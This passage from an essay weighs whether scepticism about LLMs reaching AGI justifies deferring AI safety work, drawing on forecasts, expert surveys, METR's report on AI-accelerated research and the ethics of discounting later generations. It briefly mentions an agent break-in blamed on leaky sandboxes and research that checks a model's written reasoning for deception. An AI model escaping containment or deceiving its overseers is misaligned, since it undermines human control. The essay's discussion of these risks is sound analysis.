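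Byrnes replied that he also expected LLMs to plateau, yet considered safety work overwhelmingly valuable. He explained why with a story in which aliens far better at science than Einstein and at business than Jeff Bezos are almost certainly coming to Earth, in numbers that will keep growing. Nobody knows when they will arrive or whether they will care about human welfare. People have called for preparations for decades, but hardly anyone has listened. Then a scientist, Dr S, points to some dots in the sky, says they may be the aliens, five to ten years away, and describes what they will be like. Everyone is suddenly interested, but the dots turn out to be small meteors.

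The aliens stand for AGI and the dots for LLMs. Dr S stands for someone who says LLMs will become AGI without any new ideas. Byrnes argued that Dr S's mistake is no evidence against preparing for the aliens. People are back where they were before Dr S spoke, with aliens on the way, but without knowing when they will arrive.

JWS rejected the story's premise, answering that nobody knows aliens are coming or can see signs of them in the sky. If Dr S had been right, JWS said, preparation would have been a primary concern. But if JWS had pointed a telescope at the dots and seen meteors, JWS would be very upset to find people still raising money for an anti-alien space laser instead of buying bednets, which protect people from malaria now.

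They therefore differ on whether there is good reason to expect AGI if LLMs fail. Byrnes assumes there is in his story, where the chance that the aliens come sooner or later is well over 90%. Outside the story, he pointed out that the human brain runs some algorithm that lets people invent technology, and that researchers already know quite a lot about it. He also said that 30 years is a long time in computing. Thirty years earlier, deep learning, the technique behind LLMs, was obscure, and people bragged about home computers with 8 megabytes of memory.

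Another forum member asked whether JWS thought AGI had less than a 10% chance of arriving within 50 years. JWS declined to give a number, saying the uncertainty was too deep for probabilities. Many of the arguments JWS had seen relied on someone else's guess or extended a straight line on a graph, though JWS thought this member's arguments were stronger. Deep uncertainty is a fair reason to reject Byrnes's 90%, but it doesn't establish the broad dead end, because someone that uncertain can't be confident that AGI is generations away. Byrnes's figure is also for AGI "sooner or later", not for the next few decades, when today's safety work is most likely to matter.

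In his story, Byrnes also slightly understates how much we learn from a false sighting. Suppose ten untried, independent and equally promising methods together have a 20% chance of producing AGI within 30 years. Ruling out one would lower the chance to about 18%. The failure of LLMs could have a larger effect on the chance of AGI, in either direction. It might scare investors away from AI for years, or leave researchers with huge numbers of chips to try the next idea on.

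### What a dead end does to the odds

Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of arriving within 30 years if present methods suffice, and a 20% chance if they don't. Let q be the probability that they are a dead end. Then:

P(AGI within 30 years) = (1 − q) × 90% + q × 20%

Someone who is 50% sure of a dead end should give AGI a 55% chance, someone who is 90% sure should give it 27%, and someone who is certain should give it 20%. The second column of figures below applies these odds to the safety programme described earlier, which costs $10 billion and removes 1% of the risk. It assumes a 5% chance that AGI kills everyone. The last column replaces the 20% with 1%, to represent something close to the broad dead end.

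| Confidence that present methods fail | Chance of AGI if other methods have a 20% chance | Cost per life saved | Chance of AGI if other methods have a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | $2,800 | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | $4,500 | 46% |
| 90% | 27% | $9,300 | 10% |
| 100% | 20% | $12,500 | 1% |

Doubt about current AI methods makes little difference under the US government's cost-per-life test, which the programme passes even at a 1% chance of AGI. But a donor who could save a life for $5,000 by buying bednets should fund the programme if they are 50% confident that current methods are a dead end, and refuse if they are 90% confident. JWS was writing for such donors, for whom scepticism about LLMs can be a good reason to give elsewhere.

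The last column also shows that it is hard to reach a low probability of AGI by doubting LLMs. Someone who is 90% sure that LLMs will fail, and nearly sure that everything else will fail too, still has to give AGI a 10% chance. Nine of those ten percentage points come from the possibility that LLMs succeed.

Being certain that LLMs are a dead end doesn't remove the risk either. If the 20% chance of AGI within 30 years comes from a constant yearly chance, that yearly chance is about 0.74%, and the total reaches 50% after about 93 years. Someone with this forecast can truthfully say that AGI is probably several generations away, but the 20% chance still falls within a period when many people now starting their careers will be working.

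The best way to argue for waiting is to dispute the 20%. If companies spend trillions of dollars on LLMs and fall short, intelligence may be harder to build than expected, and the next methods may fail for the same reason. One such failure would be evidence for the broad dead end but would not prove it. A sound general argument that AGI is impossible or intractable would be stronger support, but the ones examined earlier have serious gaps. Whether progress is stalling is a separate question.

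### Urgency

Byrnes considers AGI within five years implausible unless LLMs can reach it. If they can't, there is less reason to take measures that make sense only in an emergency, such as abandoning a degree to work on safety or halting all AI development next year. The case for longer projects is less affected. In the earlier example of a ten-year delay, starting work late raised the chance of being unprepared from 27% to 42%, even for a forecaster who had become certain that AGI wouldn't arrive for ten years.

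Even if LLMs fall short of AGI, they could shorten the search for a method that reaches it. In a reply to another of Byrnes's posts, a commenter imagined a clumsy LLM system, unsuitable for many purposes, that is just good enough to develop a better design within one or two more years. Byrnes could then be right that LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm, but there would be almost no extra time for safety work. The commenter didn't predict that this would happen, and doubted that anyone could know before companies had tried.

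A dead end could widen the range of possible arrival dates for AGI as well as push them back. A listener to the Chollet interview similarly suggested that AGI might be much further off than people thought, or that the world might already have enough chips and data and need only one more clever idea.

### Warning

While LLMs lead the field, outsiders can follow their progress because millions of people use them and many organisations test them. A new method might begin in a small laboratory that few people watch. If it worked, its developers could run it on chips that companies had bought for LLMs, and it might improve faster than LLMs did.

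LeCun expects plenty of warning before superhuman AI arrives. The Korean news site iNews24 reports him as saying in Seoul that AI evolves gradually in many areas, so a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. Early aeroplanes are a precedent for this, since they took decades to replace airships. But gradual change gives enough warning only if it is also slow, and LeCun's argument includes no estimate of how long it will take.

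LeCun's lack of concern doesn't depend on AGI being far away. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he blames the July break-in at Hugging Face on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test agents. He considers such incidents totally preventable. If he is right, developers still need to design better sandboxes, which is safety work they can do now. Marcus, another critic of LLMs, was less reassured by the newest systems. Because OpenAI had not explained how Astra works, he felt less confident about what it could do and what new risks it might bring, and he doubted that the world was ready.

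### Which safety work would still be useful

A change of method would make some safety work obsolete. LeCun says developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, but this may not work on a system that plans physical actions. Researchers who check an AI's written reasoning for signs of deception would have nothing to read if the new system didn't reason in words.

Policies could go out of date too. A law that applied only above a certain amount of computing power, for example, might not cover a more efficient method. Byrnes complains that many people in AI safety look at LLMs and make confident guesses about which tasks the first AGI will do well, how much computing power it will need, which companies will build it and how people will interact with it. He doesn't object to planning for an AGI based on LLMs, as long as people remember that it is only one possibility.

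Byrnes lists work that he thinks would be useful even if LLMs plateau. Governments and companies could build institutions for cooperating on safety whenever AGI approaches. Researchers could patiently explain to the public and to other experts why AGI might be dangerous. Developers could also build better sandboxes, which they will need to contain agents of any design during testing.

Byrnes's own research is narrower. He studies an AGI that would learn roughly as the brain does, by building a model of the world, predicting the results of its actions and choosing those that bring reward. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, belongs to the same broad family. Byrnes notes that if its programmers set every reward to zero, it would make random moves forever and never develop kind intentions by itself. He takes this as a reason to work out how to give such systems safe goals before anyone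 works out how to make them highly intelligent. LeCun's world models would also predict the results of actions, so some of this research might apply to them, but less of it would apply if AGI came from a third kind of method.

A commenter in a 2025 forum discussion doubted that research of this sort has any value before the technology exists. The commenter compared it to studying how a new class of psychedelic drugs affects the mind when nobody can make the drugs, simulate them or compare them with anything known. A year of experiments, the commenter argued, would be worth more than a century of thought. The commenter's other example was humanoid robots, which might make up 1% of the economy in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Six months of study at the 1% stage would probably be worth more than five years now, when the figure is about zero.

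In the drug example, researchers have no data at all. Even if current methods were a dead end, AI researchers could still learn from brains, reinforcement learning systems such as MuZero and years of experience with LLM agents, though nobody could be sure which lessons would carry over. The robot example is stronger, but in it ten years pass between the first useful evidence and widespread use, so waiting would do little harm. If AGI went from early prototypes to widespread use in two years, people who had waited might have too little time to act on what they learned.

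Another participant in that discussion replied that AGI built with a totally new method would make the situation worse, because it could invalidate many of today's most concrete safety techniques. There would certainly be more work left to do, but probably also more time to do it. Suppose preparation for an LLM-based AGI needs another 10 years, while preparation for a new method would have to start again and take 20. If each method's yearly chance of producing AGI stays constant, the 90% and 20% figures above imply a 54% chance that an LLM-based AGI arrives before preparation is complete, but only a 14% chance that one based on a new method does. Losing the earlier work would make the situation worse only if a new method were much more likely to succeed soon than assumed here, or if preparing for it took much longer.

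People who are unsure whether LLMs are a dead end can divide their effort between the two cases. At 50% confidence in a dead end, the chance of AGI within 30 years is 55%, and LLMs account for 45 of those percentage points. At 90% confidence, the chance is 27%, and LLMs account for 9 points, or a third of it. Even a committed sceptic would then have reason to support some research on making LLMs safe.

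## The evidence on whether AGI is far off

Leaving AGI to later generations makes sense only if it is a very long way off. For years the main evidence for this was the opinion of AI researchers. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never come.

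Etzioni presented the poll in MIT Technology Review as evidence that experts don't see superintelligence as a threat to humanity. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that he had asked only when it would arrive. His categories were also too broad to show that superintelligence was generations away, because a fellow who expected it in 2045 had to give the same answer as one who expected it in 2500.

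### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the research group that interviewed Hanson, has asked more precise questions of many more people. In 2016, it and others surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describe reruns of that survey with nearly the same questions. The main question was when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a higher bar than AGI.

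| Survey | Researchers | Date by which they gave this a 50% chance | Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | Share wanting more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 70% |

Researchers' median forecast for AGI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years closer, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The combined 2023 forecast also gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2027, so researchers had not ruled out an earlier date.

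AI Impacts gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. In 2023 it also asked some participants directly about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. Some researchers must therefore have given much higher figures.

Researchers who expect AGI late often want safety work too. Between 2016 and 2022, the share who wanted more of it rose by 21 percentage points while the expected date stayed about the same. The 2023 figures allow a rough calculation as well. If half the researchers expected the milestone after 2047, at least two-fifths of that half must have wanted more safety research, because the other half could supply only 50 of the 70 percentage points. (This is approximate, partly because AI Impacts did not put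 every question to every participant.)

Interviews have produced similar findings. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers disagreed about timing, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. Yet 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

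The dates are less reliable than they look. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some participants when machines would be able to carry out every task, and others when machines would be able to carry out every occupation. The median date for occupations was about 69 years later, although the two questions sound almost the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap and warns that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The median also depends on statistical choices, because each participant gave only three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts have to fit a curve to each set and then decide how to combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

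An AAAI panel asked researchers a different question for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result, which people who doubt near-term AGI often cite, supports only the narrower claim that scaling current approaches will not be enough. The question did not cover how long it would take to find whatever else was needed.

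The most recent large forecast for AGI itself comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting political events) that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050. LEAP counts a system as AGI if it outperforms the top 10% of human experts on 90% of non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as a person.

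LEAP's figures also need careful reading. In one question, panellists estimated what percentage of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and corrected it after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

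### How recent forecasts have done

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI in 2050, but forecasters have predicted many smaller advances that can be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared such predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies overestimated it a little.

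Todd's forecasts for LEAP anticipated faster AI progress than most. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had scored 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, and it reached that level in April.

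The largest forecasting error concerned research mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

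The same group's late dates for AGI once supported the argument for waiting. If researchers were off by 28 years on one of the hardest intellectual tasks they were asked about, their date for all tasks deserves less trust. But AGI isn't necessarily 28 years closer than they think, since mathematics may have been easier for AI than it looked. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

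Aggressive forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress, but not by much. In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Two of them graded its predictions and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). In July 2026, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%.

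AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades famous predictions. By September 2026, it listed five settled cases. Only one had come true, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were all too optimistic about AI. They included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

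The website and Todd measure different things. The website counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. He suggests treating a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. The website also picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Its five cases are too few to outweigh Todd's comparison, but they are a good reason to discount any single executive's date.

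### Faster progress at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, forecasts based on past progress will predict AGI too late. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic looking for evidence of this speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

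According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less specialised for benchmarks than other companies'.

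METR also guessed that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that growth in computing power for training does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

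If AGI would be 20 years away at the old pace, it would be about 10.5 years away at 1.9 times that pace, 14 at 1.4 times, and 18 at 1.1 times. The calculation assumes that the speed-up lasts but doesn't grow, and that the index measures the kind of progress AGI requires. The second assumption is more doubtful, because the index is built from tasks that are easy to mark.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the *AI 2027* group draw a much stronger conclusion. They attribute a speed-up of about 1.7 times to AI (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). Even under their most aggressive model, made less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They now expect that in 2027 a company would probably rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, unless people deliberately slow development. They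 also give a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028, AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work.

These are among the earliest published forecasts with a stated method, and they changed sharply because of one report with redacted evidence. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, call their analysis of what went wrong with their model highly preliminary, and say the new modelling may contain errors. But even if automated AI research took ten times as long to arrive as they expect, it would still come by the late 2030s.

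Other forecasters have given the same year with less support. Lee points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Benaich counted two of the previous report's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

### The case against AGI by 2032

In October 2025, the forum author who put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1% gave one of the fullest arguments that AGI is not near. The author defined AGI as a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems as humans do, and needs no more examples than they do to learn something new. A year later, some but not all parts of the argument have failed.

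The author argued that benchmarks mostly reward memory, because developers choose questions that software can mark and that LLMs have some hope of answering. The author also wrote that LLMs were brittle when they faced something new, and had yet to produce a novel scientific discovery or theoretical insight. A reader offered to bet a lot of money that AI would be producing new mathematics within two years. The author replied that the examples so far showed mathematicians using LLMs as search engines, but agreed that it would count as a novel idea if an LLM was told to read the mathematics literature and come up with new proofs, and did so. AI did this about a year later.

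The author also proposed testing an LLM on a video game it had never seen, and expected it to fail. GPT-6 Astra has since mastered unfamiliar games without instructions, as described in the previous section.

AI agents have also improved faster than the author expected. The author did not expect quick progress because developers had no collection of examples of computer work comparable to the text of the internet. Agents then reached the three-hour mark about eight months before most forecasters expected.

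The author's economic evidence has held up better. At the time, one study of customer support found that AI made the most experienced workers less productive, and another found that programmers took 19% longer with an AI coding assistant. The author inferred that AI had little practical value. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Todd says reached $100 billion a year by July 2026. But the author also made the wider claim that a technology close to AGI should be visibly replacing labour across the economy. Large effects on employment have not appeared, which is still some evidence that AI is not close to AGI.

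The author also cited self-driving cars. Driving is routine compared with science or management, yet companies had spent years failing to automate it fully. A reader pointed to data showing that Waymo's driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers. The author replied that safety is only part of competence, since a parked car is perfectly safe, and that the taxis run in selected areas with support from human staff. This argument still has some force against treating good test results as proof of general ability, but it is weaker against AGI as defined here, which concerns intellectual work.

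The author expected a shortage of training data to slow LLMs down, citing an estimate that developers might run out around 2028, which is still ahead. Todd notes that all four main sources of progress have kept working so far: training on more data, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and building better tools around them.

Finally, the author thought that even if someone soon found a better method than LLMs, it would be extremely unlikely to lead to AGI within seven years. Steven Byrnes replied by pointing to LLMs themselves, which in 2018 were the subject of a paper or two. Seven years later, researchers had written some 40,000 papers about them, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them, and they could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most people in 2018 would have called that progress extremely unlikely.

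The author pointed out that those seven years had not produced AGI and, if anything, suggested that a new method would need longer. Byrnes accepted that it might well take longer than seven years, but said the author needed to show that it almost certainly would. Byrnes is right that the argument requires this. One method that made enormous progress in seven years but stopped short of AGI is consistent with a 10% or 50% chance that the next method will reach it in that time, so the example can't support a figure below 0.1%.

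### Tasks that nobody can easily mark

A better argument for a slow arrival starts with the kinds of tasks AI has mastered. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Verifiable tasks have answers that are easy to check, such as a proof or a program that must pass a set of tests.

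The way developers train AI gives some reason to expect such a gap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and developers strengthen whatever led to success. A computer can check a million attempted proofs overnight, but plans for turning round a failing school take years to show results, and people disagree about what counts as success. AI could therefore keep improving quickly at mathematics while improving only slowly at school management.

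Much of the evidence that AGI is near comes from tasks with clear answers, including FrontierMath, the open problems and most of METR's data. This weakens the evidence, because a system could solve every such task and still not be AGI, which has to handle nearly all intellectual work.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on less tidy tasks. It covers more than 6,000 text-based tasks taken from the US government's descriptions of jobs, and uses over 60,000 judgements of AI's work from people experienced in those jobs. In the spring of 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025, at more than 70%. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

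These results show AI improving steadily across ordinary office work, but much more slowly than in mathematics, where its FrontierMath score rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months. The standard for success is also low, requiring only work of minimally sufficient quality, and the sample leaves out tasks that LLMs can't attempt.

Most jobs also require many tasks in a row. If a project has 20 steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and nobody corrects mistakes, a system that succeeds at 88% of steps finishes the project 8% of the time. At 97%, it finishes 54% of the time. An AI that checked its own work would do better. Still, the projection for 2030 is compatible with AI that helps with nearly every office job but can't be trusted to do most of them alone.

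Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They mainly argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, had already compared AI with electricity and the internet, calling all three "normal" technologies, however transformative.

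Slow adoption would give society more time to adapt to AI that companies sell. But it would not delay when a laboratory first builds AGI, and some of the dangers begin at that point. The three still want institutional reform now, and they say the most neglected defence against AI risks is making society more resilient.

### Learning on the job

Today's leading models also lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. A new employee is often not very useful in the first month but much better after a year, because experience changes how they work. An LLM, as Chollet pointed out, stops learning when its training ends. It can use the information it has during a task, but it starts the next task unchanged.

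Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that companies struggled to replace staff with LLMs mainly because the models, however clever, couldn't learn on the job. Retraining a model on each day's work isn't a simple remedy, because new training tends to overwrite older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and a single experience provides very little training data.

Developers have found a partial substitute by letting models write notes for themselves. Notes were useful to Astra in the ARC games, but its score dropped by more than a third when it had only its notes to rely on. The games are also short compared with a career, and nobody has shown that notes can replace a year's experience with a particular company and its customers.

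This is a good argument against AGI next year but a weaker one against AGI in the next few decades, because it identifies one problem that many well-funded researchers are trying to solve. In 2025, Patel himself thought there was an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as a human.

Newport makes the broader claim that many innovations are missing, but he doesn't list them in the essay, so readers can't check how many there are or which researchers have already made. One reader objected that the best models had scored no more than 2% on ARC's hardest test early in 2026 and had solved it by September. Another replied that benchmarks measure knowledge rather than intelligence. The forum author used the same defence.

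AI companies answer that their models will find the missing innovations by improving themselves. Newport dismisses this as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s and that lets them avoid technical details. METR's assessment has now supplied some of those details, and people can now measure AI's contribution to AI research. The assessment doesn't show that AI can make a conceptual breakthrough, or that the speed-up will continue until AI is superintelligent, but a sceptic now has to explain why AI will stop short of these.

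Newport also stresses that AI is much more than LLMs. He writes that the systems that won at games, predicted protein structures and drove cars through cities had very little to do with LLMs. He uses this to argue that governments could restrain the LLM companies without stopping progress in AI. The success of those systems also makes the broad dead end less likely, since researchers who gave up on LLMs could build on their methods.

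### How much room is left for a long wait

LEAP's median of 2050 is a cautious starting point, because the panel answered before the mathematical results of September and METR's report in November. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, a median 24 years away means a yearly chance of about 2.8%. AGI then has a 25% chance of arriving within 10 years, and an 18% chance of not arriving within 60. That 18% is roughly the chance of the broad dead end under this forecast.

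Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress far more often than they have overestimated it, which suggests a figure below 18%. But the yearly chance of reaching AGI might shrink if the easiest ideas come first, and forecasters' mistakes have mostly concerned tasks that a computer can mark. Those who believe the gap between these tasks and open-ended ones is fundamental could reasonably go above 18%.

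Treating the broad dead end as likely is much harder to justify. The dead end would require that progress on verifiable tasks not carry over to the rest of intellectual work, that AI's help with research not close the gap, and that every rival method also fail for generations. Ng asked people worried about extinction to estimate the chance of each step and multiply. By the same method, someone who is 80% sure of each failure, given the ones before it, should be only about 51% sure that AGI is generations away.

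## Leaving the problem to later generations or to other people

Even if AGI is generations away, it doesn't follow that people today can leave its risks to others. Line 3 of the argument for waiting is a claim about who should deal with the risk, and a forecast alone can't settle that. People who reason that a risk is "someone else's problem" accept that it may be real but leave the duty to act to other people or a later time. In a 1982 novel, Douglas Adams imagined a "Somebody Else's Problem field", which hides an object by making people assume it isn't their concern.

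People who reason this way about AGI usually rely on one or more of these claims:

- It will not affect me.
- Later people will be better placed to deal with it.
- It is not my job.
- Others are already dealing with it.

Each claim is sometimes true but needs its own evidence. For example, a researcher might expect to die before AGI arrives and still be one of the few people able to prepare for it.

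### "It will not affect me"

The chance that AGI will arrive in someone's lifetime depends on their age and on the forecast. For a 60-year-old who expects to live another 25 years, a 0.3% yearly chance of AGI means about a 7% chance that it arrives in that time. If the forecast is instead the LEAP panel's median date of 2050, the chance is about 51%. Only people who are very old, or who expect AGI very late, can be confident that it will not arrive in their lifetime.

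Even when the claim is true, it only gives that person a self-interested reason not to prepare. A government acts for citizens of all ages, and most people care about what happens after they die. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, discusses a 2003 survey that asked respondents to choose between saving 300 lives in the current generation and saving 100 lives in each of three generations. Eighty percent chose the second option. Lloyd points out that they may have just liked equal shares, but people who cared only about their own time would not have chosen that way.

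### How generations pass problems on

If most people care about later generations, something other than indifference must explain why societies often neglect them. In *We Never Had Paris*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2026) starts with a simplified model in which groups of people live one after another without overlapping. Each group cares only about its own time and can affect only the groups that come later. Each can also do things that benefit it modestly but severely harm every later group. Every group does these things, so the harm accumulates, and the fourth group suffers from what three earlier groups did. Gardiner calls this intergenerational buck-passing and thinks any reasonable ethical theory would forbid it.

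Passing a problem to later generations is harder to stop than ordinary pollution. Every country would be better off if all of them polluted less, but each is tempted to let the others make the effort. Countries can agree to penalize those that cheat. *A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner, 2006) points out that generations that never coexist can't make or enforce such an agreement. The first generation also has nothing to gain from one, because there was no earlier generation whose restraint could benefit it. If the first generation refuses to hold back, the next has no selfish reason to start.

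Gardiner thinks real people are less selfish than this, and in *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* he puts more of the blame on institutions. Markets and governments that face elections every three to five years give people few ways to turn their concern for later generations into policy, so a society can act as if nobody cared. He accepts that only evidence can show how much people care.

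Safety work fits part of this account, because one generation may pay for it and a later one benefit. Making AI more capable can have the opposite effect if companies profit now and their successors have less time to prepare. But generations overlap. A child born in 2026, for example, will be 24 in 2050. Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) calls the phrase "future generations" misleading because of this overlap.

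AGI also differs from climate change in who gets hurt. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so people who burn coal can die before most of the damage occurs. The people who build a dangerous AGI would probably be among its first victims, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful. People who expect to die before AGI arrives are more likely to leave the problem to later generations. That matters most if the generation that builds AGI doesn't have time to finish preparing on its own.

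### Whether later lives count for less

Passing risks to later people would be easier to defend if their lives mattered less. Economists often give benefits less weight the later they arrive. This makes sense for money, since people can invest a dollar today and have more later. The dispute is about whether to give people's welfare less weight simply because they live later.

In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting future well-being "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of the imagination. The philosopher Derek Parfit agreed, writing that "a mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral". Even small discount rates have large effects over long periods. At 5% a year, one death next year outweighs more than 16,000 deaths 200 years from now.

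Parfit accepted that distance in time often goes with things that matter, such as uncertainty, but he thought the link was too rough to justify a discount rate and that people should count those things directly. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of dying out from causes unrelated to AGI. A benefit 200 years away then has an 18% chance of reaching nobody, so a planner should reduce its expected value by 18%, without treating the people who would receive it as less important.

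A common argument for leaving the problem to later generations is that they will probably be richer. An extra $100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so it seems unfair to ask people today to sacrifice for wealthier descendants. In *Caring about the Distant Future*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2007) replies that planners can give less weight to gains for the rich without also giving less weight to gains that come later. Wealth also matters less when the benefit is survival, because an early death is no less bad for a rich person.

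Valuing all generations equally still raises difficulties after allowing for wealth. Suppose planners discount at only 0.1% a year and treat a given percentage change in income as equally important at every income level. They could justify giving up more than half of one year's income today to prevent a permanent 0.1% loss of income that starts in 200 years. Many people would reject that trade. This example is a good objection to demanding large sacrifices for tiny, distant gains, but a weaker one to modest spending to prevent extinction.

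Another argument is that people owe more to those close to them. Parents may put their own children first without believing that other children matter less. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta* ("delta" is the rate at which someone discounts welfare solely because it comes later), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen applies this idea to generations. Humanity as a whole, he argues, may owe more to its children than to remote descendants. He is unconvinced by Parfit's objection that such ties give no reason to discount grave harms, which would include extinction.

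Lloyd goes further and argues that closeness in time always strengthens the duty to save people. He imagines someone trapped in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. The first will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the second will destroy a town of 6,000 people in 70 years. Many people Lloyd has asked would stop the first missile, although this saves fewer people. He takes this as support for his view, but he also argues that the weight given to later people must never shrink towards zero.

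In the 2003 survey, the median respondent thought that saving 324 lives in 100 years was as good as saving 100 now, which suggests that people discount lives by about 1.2% a year. At that rate, a life saved in 30 years counts for about 70% of a life saved today. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of AGI, the safety programme's cost would rise from $25,000 to about $36,000 per life, still far below what the US government will pay. Someone could therefore reject Ramsey's view and still support the programme. Stronger duties to people nearby would matter more if AGI were centuries away, but an AGI that arrived around 2050 would affect today's children, whom people are most inclined to favour.

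### "Later people will be better placed"

People who work on the problem later will probably have better tools and know more about how AGI will work, which can sometimes justify waiting. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman on this point. He accepts raising awareness and exploring possibilities, but compares designing specific safety mechanisms now to trying to engineer airbags before anyone has thought of cars.

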